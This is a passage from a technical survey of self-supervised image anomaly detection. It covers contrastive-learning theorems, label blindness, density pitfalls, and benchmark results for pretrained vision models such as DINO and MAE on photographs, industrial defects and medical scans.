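The researchers would have to fix the augmentations and the scoring rule before seeing either set. They should also repeat the test with cats as the normal class, since a detector can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. The roughness score, the pixel model and an untrained network would serve as controls. If any of them scored well above 50% on the matched cats, the matching would have failed. Even then, the test could rule out only the cues that the researchers had thought to match or measure. They could not match every cue, because cats' and dogs' muzzles have different edges, and edges are low-level statistics too.

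## When does theory guarantee semantic features, and when does it rule them out?

A proof covers every cue that satisfies its assumptions, including cues an experimenter would not think to control for. Two theorems from 2021 give conditions under which contrastive learning captures what its designer wants, and a theorem from 2025 gives conditions under which a self-supervised detector must fail. No one has shown an error in the proofs, and the main difficulty is deciding whether photographs satisfy their assumptions.

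### What the augmentations leave alone

Suppose, as von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) do in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, that every image comes from two lists of numbers, its content c and its style s. A function f turns the two lists into an image x, and an augmentation replaces the style but keeps the content:

x = f(c, s), x̃ = f(c, s̃).

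For a photograph of a dog, the content might include the length of the ears and the style might include the brightness of the light. The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The function f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so no two combinations of content and style give the same image.
2. The augmentation never changes any part of c.
3. Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes, it can take any value close to its old one.
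4. Content and style vary continuously, and every combination can occur, so p(c, s) > 0, though some combinations may be rare.

The network g outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L(g) = E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where E is an average over pairs of copies and H is the entropy, which is highest when the outputs are spread evenly. Any smooth network that reaches the lowest possible loss then satisfies g(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h. From its output one could work out the content exactly. The usual contrastive loss behaves like this one when the number of other images is very large, so the result applies to SimCLR in that limit.

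The proof has two main steps. If the output depended on the brightness of the light anywhere, some augmentations would change the brightness and with it the output, and the first term would rise above zero. So the output depends on the content alone. The entropy term then stops the network from dropping any of the content, because a smooth function of four variables can't spread its outputs evenly over five dimensions. With ear length as the only content variable, the network could output the share of dogs with shorter ears, which is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and determines the ear length. (The proof by Robinson and colleagues that a network can drop a feature at the lowest loss doesn't contradict this, because in their setting a single feature could fill the whole output space.)

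Style can depend on content. Arctic hares, for instance, match their surroundings, so the kind of animal partly determines the colours in the picture. In a simulation with five content variables and five style variables, the learned features explained at least 98% of the variation in content. They explained 7% of the variation in style when the two were independent, but 80% when style depended on content. So even if a network discards style, as the theorem requires, its features can still predict style well through the content.

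### The theorem on rendered pictures

Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained SimCLR on computer-generated pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, each with a known position, colour and lighting. The first column below gives a linear classifier's accuracy at naming the object, compared with about 0.14 for guessing. The other columns give the share of variation that the features explain.

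| Augmentations | Object class | Background hue | Object hue | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| Rotation | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Colour changes | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Large crops and colour changes | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Small crops and colour changes | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.93 |

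None of these alterations changes the object's class, so by the theorem the class should count as content in every row. But the network trained with small crops alone learned the background colour perfectly and nothing about the object, because two crops of one picture share a background colour and that was enough to match them. Changing the colours as well removed this shortcut, and accuracy on the class rose from chance to perfect.

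The failures seem to come from the augmentations. When the researchers changed the position, hue or rotation in the underlying scene and rendered it again, a linear classifier could identify the object every time. But rotating a finished image also moves the object, and changing its colours creates combinations that the renderer would never produce. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out further gaps between theory and practice, since real training uses a limited number of images and may not find the lowest loss. The theorem also assumes continuous variables, whereas categories such as dog and cat are discrete.

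The features in the last row predict every object's class correctly, but they also explain 93% of the variation in the spotlight's position. This is odd because von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the class as the only content that remains after cropping and colour changes. Light falls on an object from the same side in both copies, apart from mirroring, so encoding the spotlight's position could help the network match them.

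"Content" in this theorem means whatever the augmentations preserve. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge this and advise caution in medical imaging, where a standard augmentation might alter the sign of a disease. The definition also complicates the dispute about texture, because cropping and recolouring a photograph of a tiger usually leaves stripes in both copies but often cuts off part of the outline. Taken literally, the theorem guarantees that the network will learn the stripes but doesn't guarantee that it will learn the outline.

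### Classes as connected groups of pictures

A different theorem avoids dividing images into content and style. In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) imagine a graph whose points are all the augmented copies of all possible natural images. A link joins two copies if the same photograph could produce both. Its weight is

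w(x, x′) = E[A(x | x̄) · A(x′ | x̄)],

where x̄ is a random photograph and A(x | x̄) is the probability that augmenting it gives x.

Two French bulldogs may look quite different, but a long series of other bulldogs, each similar to the next, can connect them through shared copies. A husky and a Birman cat almost never produce the same copy. The graph therefore consists of densely linked clusters, perhaps one for each breed, with hardly any links between dogs and cats. Few of these links appear in an actual training set, because two training photographs almost never yield identical copies. The theory relies on the network to generalise from the training photographs to the graph of all possible photographs.

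HaoChen and colleagues use a variant of the contrastive loss,

L(f) = −2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x⁺ is another copy of the same photograph and x⁻ is a copy of a random one. They prove that minimising it amounts to spectral clustering, a standard way of finding groups in a graph. The features place copies from the same cluster in similar positions, which lets a linear classifier separate the classes.

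The guarantee depends on two quantities. The first, α, is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees only an augmented copy and has to name the class of the original. The second, ρ, measures how tightly each cluster holds together. If one divides the graph into more groups than it has clusters, at least one group must send a share ρ or more of its link weight outside. With enough output dimensions (more than twice the number of clusters), the error of a linear probe is at most of the order of

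α/ρ².

If α is one in 100,000 and ρ is 5%, this ratio is 0.004. If bulldogs fall into two groups joined by only 0.1% of their links, the ratio rises to 10, and a bound above 1 doesn't constrain an error rate. The bound also omits constants and logarithmic factors, so these figures only indicate its scale. HaoChen and colleagues expect α to be far smaller than ρ² for photographs, since ordinary crops and noise seldom make images from different classes coincide. This is plausible when the images show a whole husky and a whole cat, but less so when they are tight crops of brown fur.

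The theorem allows a class to consist of several separate clusters, so the same features can serve to tell breeds apart or to tell dogs from cats, even if no one knows in advance which labels will be used. But it covers only a probe fitted with labels, on classes that were all present in the population. If a detector is trained only on dogs, its graph contains no cats, and the theorem doesn't determine what features a cat will get. The content theorem has a similar gap, because it fixes the network's output only for the kinds of content that occur in training.

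### Lemons and limes, sixes and nines

Colour changes can break both guarantees. Lemons and limes differ mainly in colour. If the augmentation can give either fruit any hue, colour becomes style, and the content theorem then implies that the network will discard it. If we ignore the fruits' small differences in shape, their augmented copies coincide in the graph, and no classifier could tell which fruit a copy came from. With equal numbers of each, α is then one half. Since ρ can't exceed 1, the bound gives no useful guarantee.

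Rotation does the same to the digits 6 and 9. Suppose, for simplicity, that every 9 is a 6 turned upside down. A network trained to ignore half turns must give both digits the same features, so a detector trained on 6s would have an AUROC of 50% against 9s under any scoring rule. A network trained on 6s to predict the rotation instead would confidently classify an upright 9 as an upside-down 6, and a detector could use that error to identify the 9. The theorems above cover only alterations that the network must ignore.

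### Label blindness, premise by premise

In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?*, Hong Yang, Qi Yu and Travis Desell prove a negative result that they call label blindness. It has four premises:

1. An image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, so knowing one gives no information about the other.
2. The answer to the self-supervised task, y₁, depends only on x₁.
3. The label y₂, which decides whether an image is normal or anomalous, depends only on x₂.
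4. Training produces a representation z that contains everything needed for the task and nothing more.

In symbols, the fourth premise says that z is sufficient for y₁ and minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β sets how much the task counts. Storing anything about x₂ would increase the first term without helping with the task. The best representation therefore has I(x₂; z) = 0, and so it reveals nothing about the label either.

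Selecting the normal training images by their labels doesn't help. The two parts are independent, so keeping only images with certain values of x₂ doesn't change the distribution of x₁. Normal images and anomalies then have the same distribution of features, and a detector can do no better than chance.

For example, let each picture show a coloured shape. Half the shapes are red, 30% are green and 20% are blue, whatever the shape. The training set contains discs and squares, and the anomalies are stars. If the network encodes only colour, the detector might score each picture by how rare its colour is, with 0.5 for red, 0.7 for green and 0.8 for blue. A random star scores higher than a random disc or square with probability

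0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.31,

and they tie with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.31 + 0.19 = 50%. Any other score based on colour would give the same result.

The result changes when colour is no longer independent of shape. If 20% of the stars are red, 30% are green and 50% are blue, while the discs and squares keep their old colours, the same detector reaches an AUROC of 69.5%, although the network still can't distinguish stars from squares by shape. A benchmark whose anomalies have their own typical colours can therefore fail to reveal that a network doesn't encode shape at all.

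### Does training really discard everything else?

The fourth premise is the hardest to accept. Yang, Yu and Desell regard this kind of compression as a general property of deep networks, but the contrastive loss does not explicitly penalise storing extra information, and its entropy term rewards the network for encoding more of what the augmentations preserve. In the ideal case of the content theorem, the only labels a contrastive network could not predict would be those that depend on style, such as the colour of a lemon.

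Experiments also show that networks keep information their training task doesn't require. For example, the features of Sohn and colleagues' rotation network separated faces with glasses from faces without them much better than features from random weights did, although glasses hardly help to determine which way up a face is. A network that kept only what the rotation task required shouldn't have separated them so well.

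To cover cases that fall short of full independence, Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality, which relates information to error. If P is the probability of naming the wrong label among n, then

H_b(P) + P log(n − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label and H_b(P) is the uncertainty about whether an error has occurred. With seven equally common facial expressions and no information, the error is at least 6/7, or 86%, which is what guessing gives. With a tenth of a bit of information about the expression, it is still at least 71%.

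But naming a label is harder than noticing a new one. If a feature records only whether a face is happy, someone using it to name the expression would be wrong 71% of the time, because six of the seven expressions look identical. Yet the same feature could perfectly separate happy faces from the rest if they were the anomalies. A high naming error therefore doesn't imply that detection will fail, and the step from strict to approximate blindness remains plausible but unproven.

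### Holding out expressions, cars and dishes

Yang, Yu and Desell tested for blindness by randomly choosing a quarter of a dataset's classes as anomalies and training on the rest, repeating this three times with different splits. Their main datasets cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. They call the test adjacent out-of-distribution detection, and it resembles Ahmed and Courville's method of holding out classes.

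They trained ResNet-50 networks on 64 by 64 pixel images, using labels, SimCLR or rotation prediction. The table's results for SimCLR and rotation prediction use Mahalanobis distance from the normal data as the score. The diffusion detector masks parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in and measures the difference from the original. CLIPN uses a network trained on captioned images to compare an image with written class names. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, and the table includes only one of the diffusion detector's two scoring rules and one of CLIPN's three.

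| Method | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, classifier confidence | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 | 85.3 | 78.3 |
| SimCLR | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
| Rotation | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 71.1 | 47.9 |
| Diffusion | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 | – | – |
| CLIPN | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 | – | – |

On faces and cars, the three detectors trained without labels or captions did little better than guessing. The SimCLR detector couldn't reliably tell a new facial expression from a familiar one, and Yang, Yu and Desell's heatmaps show that its network doesn't respond strongly to the eyebrows or mouth. The same kind of detector, also trained on faces, reached 99.7% when it only had to tell faces from CIFAR-10 photographs of other things, such as lorries.

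CLIPN's results depend on its training captions, which often name a car's make and model but use the word "angry" with pictures such as a clenched fist. The network trained on labels also had trouble telling new expressions from familiar ones. When its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar expressions, it accepted 88.2% of new ones.

These results fit label blindness, but they don't establish it. The distance score may have failed to use information that the features contained, and an oracle like the one Li and colleagues trained would have been the natural check. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a gap between such an oracle and unsupervised detectors on other data. It also reports that a widely used benchmark counted a class from the training data as an anomaly. Correcting that mistake raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so even a result below chance may come from an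 error in the benchmark.

Sohn and colleagues' results give direct reason to doubt that the rotation features for CIFAR-100 lacked information about the categories. In their tests, rotation features separated one group of CIFAR-100 categories from the others with an AUROC of 81.9%. Rotation features scored 47.9% here, but this test is much harder, with 75 varied normal classes, and features that carry category information can still fail it.

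The SimCLR networks may also have done worse because Yang, Yu and Desell trained them to ignore random rotations, among other augmentations. A similar choice lowered the score of Tack and colleagues' detector by 11 points on CIFAR-10. The small images may have further reduced performance on cars, because one car model can differ from another by the shape of a headlight.

### How often is the label independent of the task?

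Exact independence is probably rare for kinds of object in natural photographs. Being a frog affects an animal's colour, skin, outline, posture and usual surroundings. A network that encodes any of these has some information about frogs, though perhaps not the kind people would call semantic. The CIFAR-10 results, all well above 50%, suggest the same.

Attributes that many objects share come closer to satisfying the premise. Anyone can smile or frown in any lighting and against any background, so the features that distinguish one person's photograph from another's may have little to do with expression. Car models fit the premise less well. Body shape differs between car models and remains visible in many crops, so encoding it could help a contrastive network tell images apart. The poor result for cars may therefore have more to do with resolution or scoring than with independence.

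Yang, Yu and Desell argue more generally that any training objective that compresses images must leave out information about some label. They conclude that no single method can detect anomalies from unlabelled data for every possible set of labels. That is right, but the label might be one nobody cares about, such as whether an image contains an odd number of blades of grass. Experiments are still needed to show whether a given training task leaves out the difference between dogs and cats.

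They also prove that one can never rule out unfamiliar classes that overlap with the training data. A class that makes up 1% of all images is missing from 37% of random samples of 100. With samples of 1,000, the chance of missing it falls to about one in 23,000, but it never reaches zero at any sample size. Real collections also aren't random samples. For example, a set of medical images assembled today can't include a disease that first appears next year.

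Their practical advice is milder than the theorem. They consider unlabelled detectors useful when anomalies will differ clearly from the normal data, when the training task is closely related to the labels, or when missing a similar class does little harm. For example, a system that only needs to detect disease of any kind still works if it mistakes a new disease for a known one. In other cases, they suggest adding a few labels.

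The most substantial follow-up comes from the same group and applies the argument to learning from labels. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) consider a network that learns to name diseases from X-rays. Every training image is an X-ray, so the features that distinguish X-rays from other images don't help to tell diseases apart, and a fully compressed representation would discard them. One of their networks, trained on medical images, accepted 53% of handwritten digits as familiar when set to accept 95% of medical images. A pretrained network that they didn't adjust to the new data failed in the opposite way, accepting only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of those from new classes within the domain.

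Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. Still, the sequel makes label blindness seem less specific to self-supervision, because training on human labels can cause the same problem.

### Recovering the content is not enough

Even if contrastive learning recovered the content perfectly, a detector would still need to turn the features into an anomaly score. A common choice is to flag images where the density of normal features is low. Le Lan and Dinh proved that this density depends almost without limit on how the data is represented. For practically any continuous positive score, some invertible change of representation makes the density of every image equal to that score.

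For example, suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, with 90% of normal images spread evenly over the lower half and 10% over the upper half. The densities are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the upper half looks unusual. Stretching the lower half to 18 times its length neither adds nor removes information about any image, but it reduces the density there to 0.1. The upper half, still at 0.2, now looks more normal than the lower half.

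Le Lan and Dinh point out that limiting the features to semantic ones doesn't help, because one can stretch an axis for ear length as easily as an axis for brightness. Requiring a standard distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve, doesn't help either. For any normal image and any anomaly, Le Lan and Dinh construct a transformation that swaps their densities but keeps the overall distribution the same.

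This means the content theorem doesn't guarantee detection. The theorem recovers content only up to an invertible function h, and an invertible function can rearrange the densities. The problem is worse at the lowest loss, where the entropy term spreads the features of normal images evenly over the whole output space. The density is then the same everywhere, so a threshold can't separate normal images from anomalies. Sohn and colleagues found nearly the same problem with large batches, and their remedies work by avoiding the solution that minimizes the loss.

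Le Lan and Dinh chose their transformations to make density-based detection fail, and few networks would learn them by accident. Their result shows that density alone can't guarantee detection, though it can still work well on many features. But detection can also fail with a representation that wasn't chosen for that purpose. They describe an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the shades of black cover a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white pixels do, so both groups have the same density, and a density threshold flags a rare dark grey instead.

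One solution is to compare two densities, p(x)/q(x), where q describes a background of possible anomalies. Changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. In the stretched-feature example, a background spread evenly from 0 to 1 gives ratios of 1.8 and 0.2 both before and after the stretching. Serrà and colleagues' correction for file size is a comparison of this kind, with a compressor supplying the background. This approach requires guessing what anomalies look like.

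A perfect rotation predictor also makes such a comparison, with rotated photographs as the background, so its answer doesn't depend on how the pixels are recorded. But that background contains only rotated dogs, so the predictor can classify an upright cat as normal.

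## Do large pretrained self-supervised models settle the question?

Large pretrained models settle one part of the question, because they show that a network can learn to separate kinds of object very well without labels. They don't settle whether such a network would detect a kind of object missing from its training images, because those images now number in the millions or billions and include most of the things researchers use as anomalies.

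The small detectors on which the dispute began trained on the normal data alone, such as a few thousand photographs of dogs. In the newer approach, researchers train a network once on a large and varied collection and then freeze it. To build a detector for dogs, they pass the dog photographs through the frozen network and store the features. A new image x gets the anomaly score

s(x) = (1/k) Σₘ ‖f(x) − f(xₘ)‖,

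where f(x) is its feature vector and xₘ runs over the k stored images with the nearest features. Hoshen (2023), in *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection*, describes an early detector that used only the two nearest images and outperformed the best methods of its time, although its network had trained on ImageNet with labels.

Varied training images probably also ease the problem that contrastive detectors had when every photograph in a batch showed a dog. If the batch also contains cats, ships and kitchens, the network can spread out its features by separating images of different kinds of things.

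### How DINO learns from a copy of itself

Many of these detectors use DINO, a family of networks from Meta. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first version. It works best with a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and computes a feature vector for each. An additional vector, the class token, gathers information from the whole image.

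Training uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. They receive different crops of one photograph, and each turns its class token into a list of probabilities over outputs that have no assigned meaning. The student learns to match the teacher by minimising

L = −Σᵢ p_teacher(i) · log p_student(i).

With three outputs, the teacher might give 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.89. A perfect match would lower the loss to 0.80. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights, so training uses no labels. The two networks could match by giving every image the same output. To make this harder, the method subtracts a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops one output from dominating for all images.

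In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) added a second task. They hid some patches from the student but not the teacher, and trained the student to predict the teacher's output for each hidden patch. They also used a loss term that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. They trained their largest network, which has 1.1 billion parameters, on 142 million images.

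Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled this up to about 7 billion parameters and found that the two kinds of feature can come into conflict. In long training runs of large models, the patch features get worse, and Siméoni and colleagues attribute this to a conflict with high-level understanding of the whole image. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, records how similar each patch is to every other patch in the same image,

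Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ,

where xᵢ is the normalised feature vector of patch i. It then pulls this table of similarities towards the one from an earlier teacher, whose patch features were still good. The features themselves may change as long as the similarities stay close to the earlier ones.

Masked reconstruction also hides patches but trains the network to restore pixels, not features. He, Chen and colleagues hide 75% of each image in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021). For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches, the network receives 49 patches and fills in the other 147. Their method, MAE, reached 87.8% on ImageNet after further training with labels, but that training can change the features, so this figure is weak evidence of what the network had learned without labels.

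### Reading categories from frozen features

A linear probe gives a fairer comparison because it does not change the features. The table shows ImageNet probe accuracies for transformers, as listed in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

| Network | Training signal | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Hidden pixels | 68.0 |
| MoCo v3 | Contrastive | 76.7 |
| DINO | Teacher's output for the whole image | 78.2 |
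| TIPS | Captions | 81.8 |
| DINOv2 | Teacher's output for the whole image and for patches | 84.5 |

For comparison, *ViTAMINS* gives 81.8% for a network trained with labels. DINOv2 is nearly three points ahead of that, whereas RotNet's deepest layer trailed a network trained with labels by 14 points in the 2019 experiments. However, DINOv2 was trained on over a hundred times as many images as ImageNet contains. Siméoni and colleagues likewise find that DINOv3 performs about as well as networks trained on captions on tasks that concern the whole image, and much better on tasks that concern individual regions.

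A detector has no labels for fitting a probe, so it matters more whether images of the same kind lie close together. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that DINO's features from a convolutional ResNet-50 give 75.3% accuracy with a linear probe and 67.5% when each image takes its category from its nearest neighbours. With a transformer, the figures are 78.2% and 76.1%, so the gap shrinks from about eight points to two. In the transformer's features, the distances that a detector uses therefore also reflect category.

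### Nearly solving the standard benchmark

Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested such features on CIFAR-10 in *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, treating each class in turn as the normal one. They used nearest-neighbour distances with all the frozen networks in the table.

| Detector | Training images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shifts | Normal class only | 90.1 |
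| CSI | Normal class only | 94.3 |
| Frozen MAE | ImageNet, no labels | 78.1 |
| Frozen ResNet | ImageNet, with labels | 92.5 |
| Frozen DINO | ImageNet, no labels | 97.1 |
| DINO, trained further | ImageNet, then the normal class | 98.4 |

Frozen DINO has half the error of CSI, the best of the detectors trained from scratch, and a little more training on the normal class nearly halves the error again. DINO also outperforms the network trained with labels, although the two have different architectures.

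MAE's result shows that scale and varied data are not enough for a network to capture semantic content. Its features also come from ImageNet, yet they do worse than Golan and El-Yaniv's rotation detector, a much smaller network that trained on a single class and reached 86.0%. When Reiss and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of several images, MAE's matches were mostly similar in colour, while DINO's showed similar content. They suggest that rebuilding pixels rewards a network for encoding local detail. The pretext task therefore still determines much of the result, as it did for small networks.

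### Birds among birds, and bicycles among vehicles

The same DINO features do much worse when the normal data are varied. With one bird species as normal and others as anomalies, DINO reached an AUROC of 93.9%. When Reiss and colleagues reversed the test, treating one of 20 species as the anomaly and the other 19 as normal, the AUROC fell to 74.5%. The network and the kinds of photograph stayed the same, but an unfamiliar bird now only had to resemble one of those 19 species to pass as normal.

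Everyday scenes are harder still. In a test built from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs that each show many objects, the normal images might show vehicles but no bicycle, while the anomalies contain a bicycle. DINO scored 61.5% on whole images and 73.4% when Reiss and colleagues cropped out the individual objects. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the surroundings, but related objects remain hard to separate even when cropped.

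Better features alone can't resolve every case, because people disagree about what counts as an anomaly. Reiss and colleagues describe two companies that monitor cars, one looking for new models and the other for unusual driving. Each would consider the other's discoveries false alarms. A general network's pretraining doesn't determine which company will use it.

### How irrelevant features hide an anomaly

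Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, argue that richer features can even make detection worse. In their toy model, each normal example has d attributes, all independent and each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An anomaly differs in only one attribute, whose mean is Δ instead of 0. The detector doesn't know which attribute matters, so it flags any example that lies far from the centre overall, as measured by

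‖x‖² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d².

This sum has mean d and variance 2d for normal examples, and mean d + Δ² and variance 2d + 4Δ² for anomalies. An anomaly raises the mean by a fixed Δ², while the random variation in the sum grows with d.

Suppose the anomalies lie three standard deviations from normal in their one unusual attribute, and the threshold lets 5% of normal examples trigger a false alarm. The detector then catches this share of anomalies:

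| Attributes in the representation | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 7.5% |

With 1,000 attributes, the detector hardly does better than flagging 5% of everything at random. Reiss and colleagues prove that for large d, the advantage over random flagging is about

Δ² · exp(−y²/2) / √(4πd),

where y sets the threshold (1.645 for 5% false alarms). A hundred times as many attributes therefore reduces the advantage to a tenth. No information has disappeared, since someone who knew to check only the first attribute would still catch at least 85%. Mahalanobis distance wouldn't help either, because the attributes in the model are already independent and equally variable.

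The same arithmetic suggests why differences in the kind of object are easier to detect than other differences. A cat differs from dogs in many ways at once. If an anomaly shifts 20 of the 1,000 attributes by three standard deviations each, the detector catches about 98% of such anomalies. Hoshen's example of the opposite case is birds with unusually long beaks among ordinary birds. If a network also encodes species, pose and background, variation in those attributes can hide the difference in beak length.

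Real features are neither independent nor equally variable, so the model illustrates a mechanism but doesn't predict how any particular network will behave. Reiss and colleagues found a similar pattern in medical records, where the normal cases were people without diabetes. Detection improved as they added the four most relevant of eight measurements, then got worse with each of the other four.

### Faces, hairstyles and the angle of a car

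To test whether pretrained networks have this problem, Reiss and colleagues scored the same features with nearest-neighbour distances, which need only normal images, and with a linear probe trained on labelled normal and anomalous images. Like the oracle of Li and colleagues, the probe can reveal a difference that is present in the features but unused. The table shows AUROCs when one value of each attribute, such as one facial expression, is treated as normal.

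| What differs in the anomalies | CSI, distances | CSI, probe | DINO, distances | DINO, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 91.7 | 86.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Direction the car faces | 73.1 | 93.6 | 91.1 | 97.3 |
| Height of the camera | 69.8 | 88.2 | 77.4 | 83.7 |
| Person's identity | 83.2 | 85.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Facial expression | 53.8 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| Hair colour | 50.2 | 80.9 | 58.5 | 87.1 |
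| Beard style | 50.8 | 87.8 | 60.6 | 94.2 |

DINO detects unfamiliar people and car models almost perfectly, but distances alone barely separate unfamiliar expressions or hair colours from familiar ones, though the probe shows that the features do encode these differences.

The row for expressions is also relevant to label blindness, because Yang, Yu and Desell's SimCLR detector failed on new expressions too, but they had no probe to show why. CSI, which was trained only on the normal faces, seems to lack much of the information about expression, since even the probe reaches only 66.0%. DINO has most of that information, but its distances hardly reflect it. Large-scale pretraining appears to supply the missing information but leave the problem of separating it from everything else the model encodes.

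Choosing the relevant attribute requires some guidance. Reiss and colleagues adapted a pretrained network by training it to classify that attribute among the normal images, then made the test harder by allowing the attribute several normal values. For facial expressions, the AUROC was 70.8%, compared with 54.7% for the same kind of network without this training. But training on the wrong attribute made detection worse. When the anomalies were unfamiliar people, the unadapted network scored 97.5%, while one trained to classify head angle scored 72.8%.

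### Do the features keep scratches as well?

Features that captured only what images depict should be poor at detecting scratches. Zou, Jeong and colleagues (2022) raised a similar concern about contrastive training in *SPot-the-Difference Self-Supervised Pre-training for Anomaly Detection and Segmentation*. A contrastive network learns to give a whole dog and a crop of its head similar features, which they argue makes it ignore local detail. They added a task in which the network must distinguish an image from a copy with one small, blended-in patch. In one test, where training also included examples of defects, this raised average precision at locating defects by 5.9 points over SimSiam, a related method.

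Later networks detect defects very well without that task. Guo and colleagues freeze a pretrained transformer, train a second network to reconstruct its patch features from normal images, and count badly reconstructed patches as anomalous. On the factory photographs of MVTec-AD, at the same low resolution, the AUROC was 99.3% with DINOv2, 99.2% with DINO, 98.7% with MoCo v3, 97.7% with a network trained on labels and 97.3% with MAE. With DINOv3 and larger images, the AUROC reached 99.9%.

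MAE again comes last, but it trails DINO by only two points here, compared with 19 on CIFAR-10. Its features are evidently much better suited to recognizing surfaces than kinds of object.

Poor ImageNet probe accuracy may indicate that a network is a poor choice for detecting defects, but the probe is little help in choosing among good networks. Guo and colleagues also report that probe accuracy strongly predicts how well a network detects defects, with an R² of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect fit), which would suggest that semantic quality and sensitivity to defects go together. However, for the eight networks that have probe accuracies and were tested at low resolution, R² is only 0.54, and it falls to 0.09 without MAE. BEiTv2 and D-iGPT have similar probe accuracies, 80.1% and 80.5%, but scored 97.7% and 99.2% on defects.

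Differences between networks are clearer when the detector has less to learn from. In *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors*, Zhai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave their detector one photograph of a normal item for each kind of product.

| Frozen network | Training signal | AUROC on MVTec-AD |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 96.1 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 95.2 |
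| DINO | Images alone | 88.3 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 87.8 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.0 |
| Wide ResNet | Labels | 73.1 |

Captions and labels seldom mention scratches, so training on them does little to make a network encode them. The tenth of DINOv3's twelve layers gave the best features, while much earlier layers and the last layer gave worse results. Guo and colleagues use the third to the tenth layers. A network can therefore keep fine detail in its patch features and middle layers even if the vector summarising the whole image loses some of it.

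These scores should be compared with the same baseline as the older ones. Yi and colleagues' untrained network already reached 90.4% across 27 industrial categories, which means much of the performance on defects doesn't depend on pretraining. Sensitivity to detail can also cause false detections. Zhai and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged stains on the platform under a circuit board as defects.

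DINOv2 and DINOv3 do less well at detecting anomalies when each part looks normal and only the combination is wrong. Hoshen gives the example of a product that should contain two screws, two washers and two nuts but has one washer and three nuts. Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, built a detector that compares each DINOv3 patch with stored normal patches from nearby positions. Its AUROC was 96.8% on MVTec-AD but 76.8% on MVTec-LOCO, a dataset that includes errors of this kind. The detector's design may explain the lower score as much as the features do, because it scores an image by its most abnormal patch and doesn't count parts.

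### From photographs to medical scans

Medical scans are a useful test because DINOv2 probably trained on very few of them. In *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture*, Schulthess and Konukoglu (2025) grouped the DINOv2 features of patches from healthy scans into about 120 to 150 clusters. They scored each new patch by its similarity to the nearest cluster centre. The method reached an AUROC of 96.2% at finding brain tumour pixels.

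Erdil, Schulthess and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Autoregressive Modeling of DINOv3 Embeddings for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, compared features with raw pixels more directly. They trained a density model that predicts each patch's DINOv3 features from the patches before it, and a model of the same kind that works on pixels. Average precision at locating the anomalies was:

| Scans | Raw pixels | DINOv3 features |
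|---|---|---|
| Brain | 11.0 | 73.9 |
| Retina | 15.1 | 60.4 |
| Liver | 4.1 | 6.2 |

Density models of pixels had failed on photographs partly because they give simple images high densities regardless of content. Erdil and colleagues expected DINO's features to make the density depend less on such low-level statistics. The brain and retina results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the features might also help by describing texture more compactly than pixels do.

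A newer model isn't always better. Erdil and colleagues also tested a detector that stores healthy patches and looks up the nearest one. Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 raised its average precision from 58.0% to 69.5% on brains, but lowered it from 14.3% to 5.4% on livers.

### What do the patches encode?

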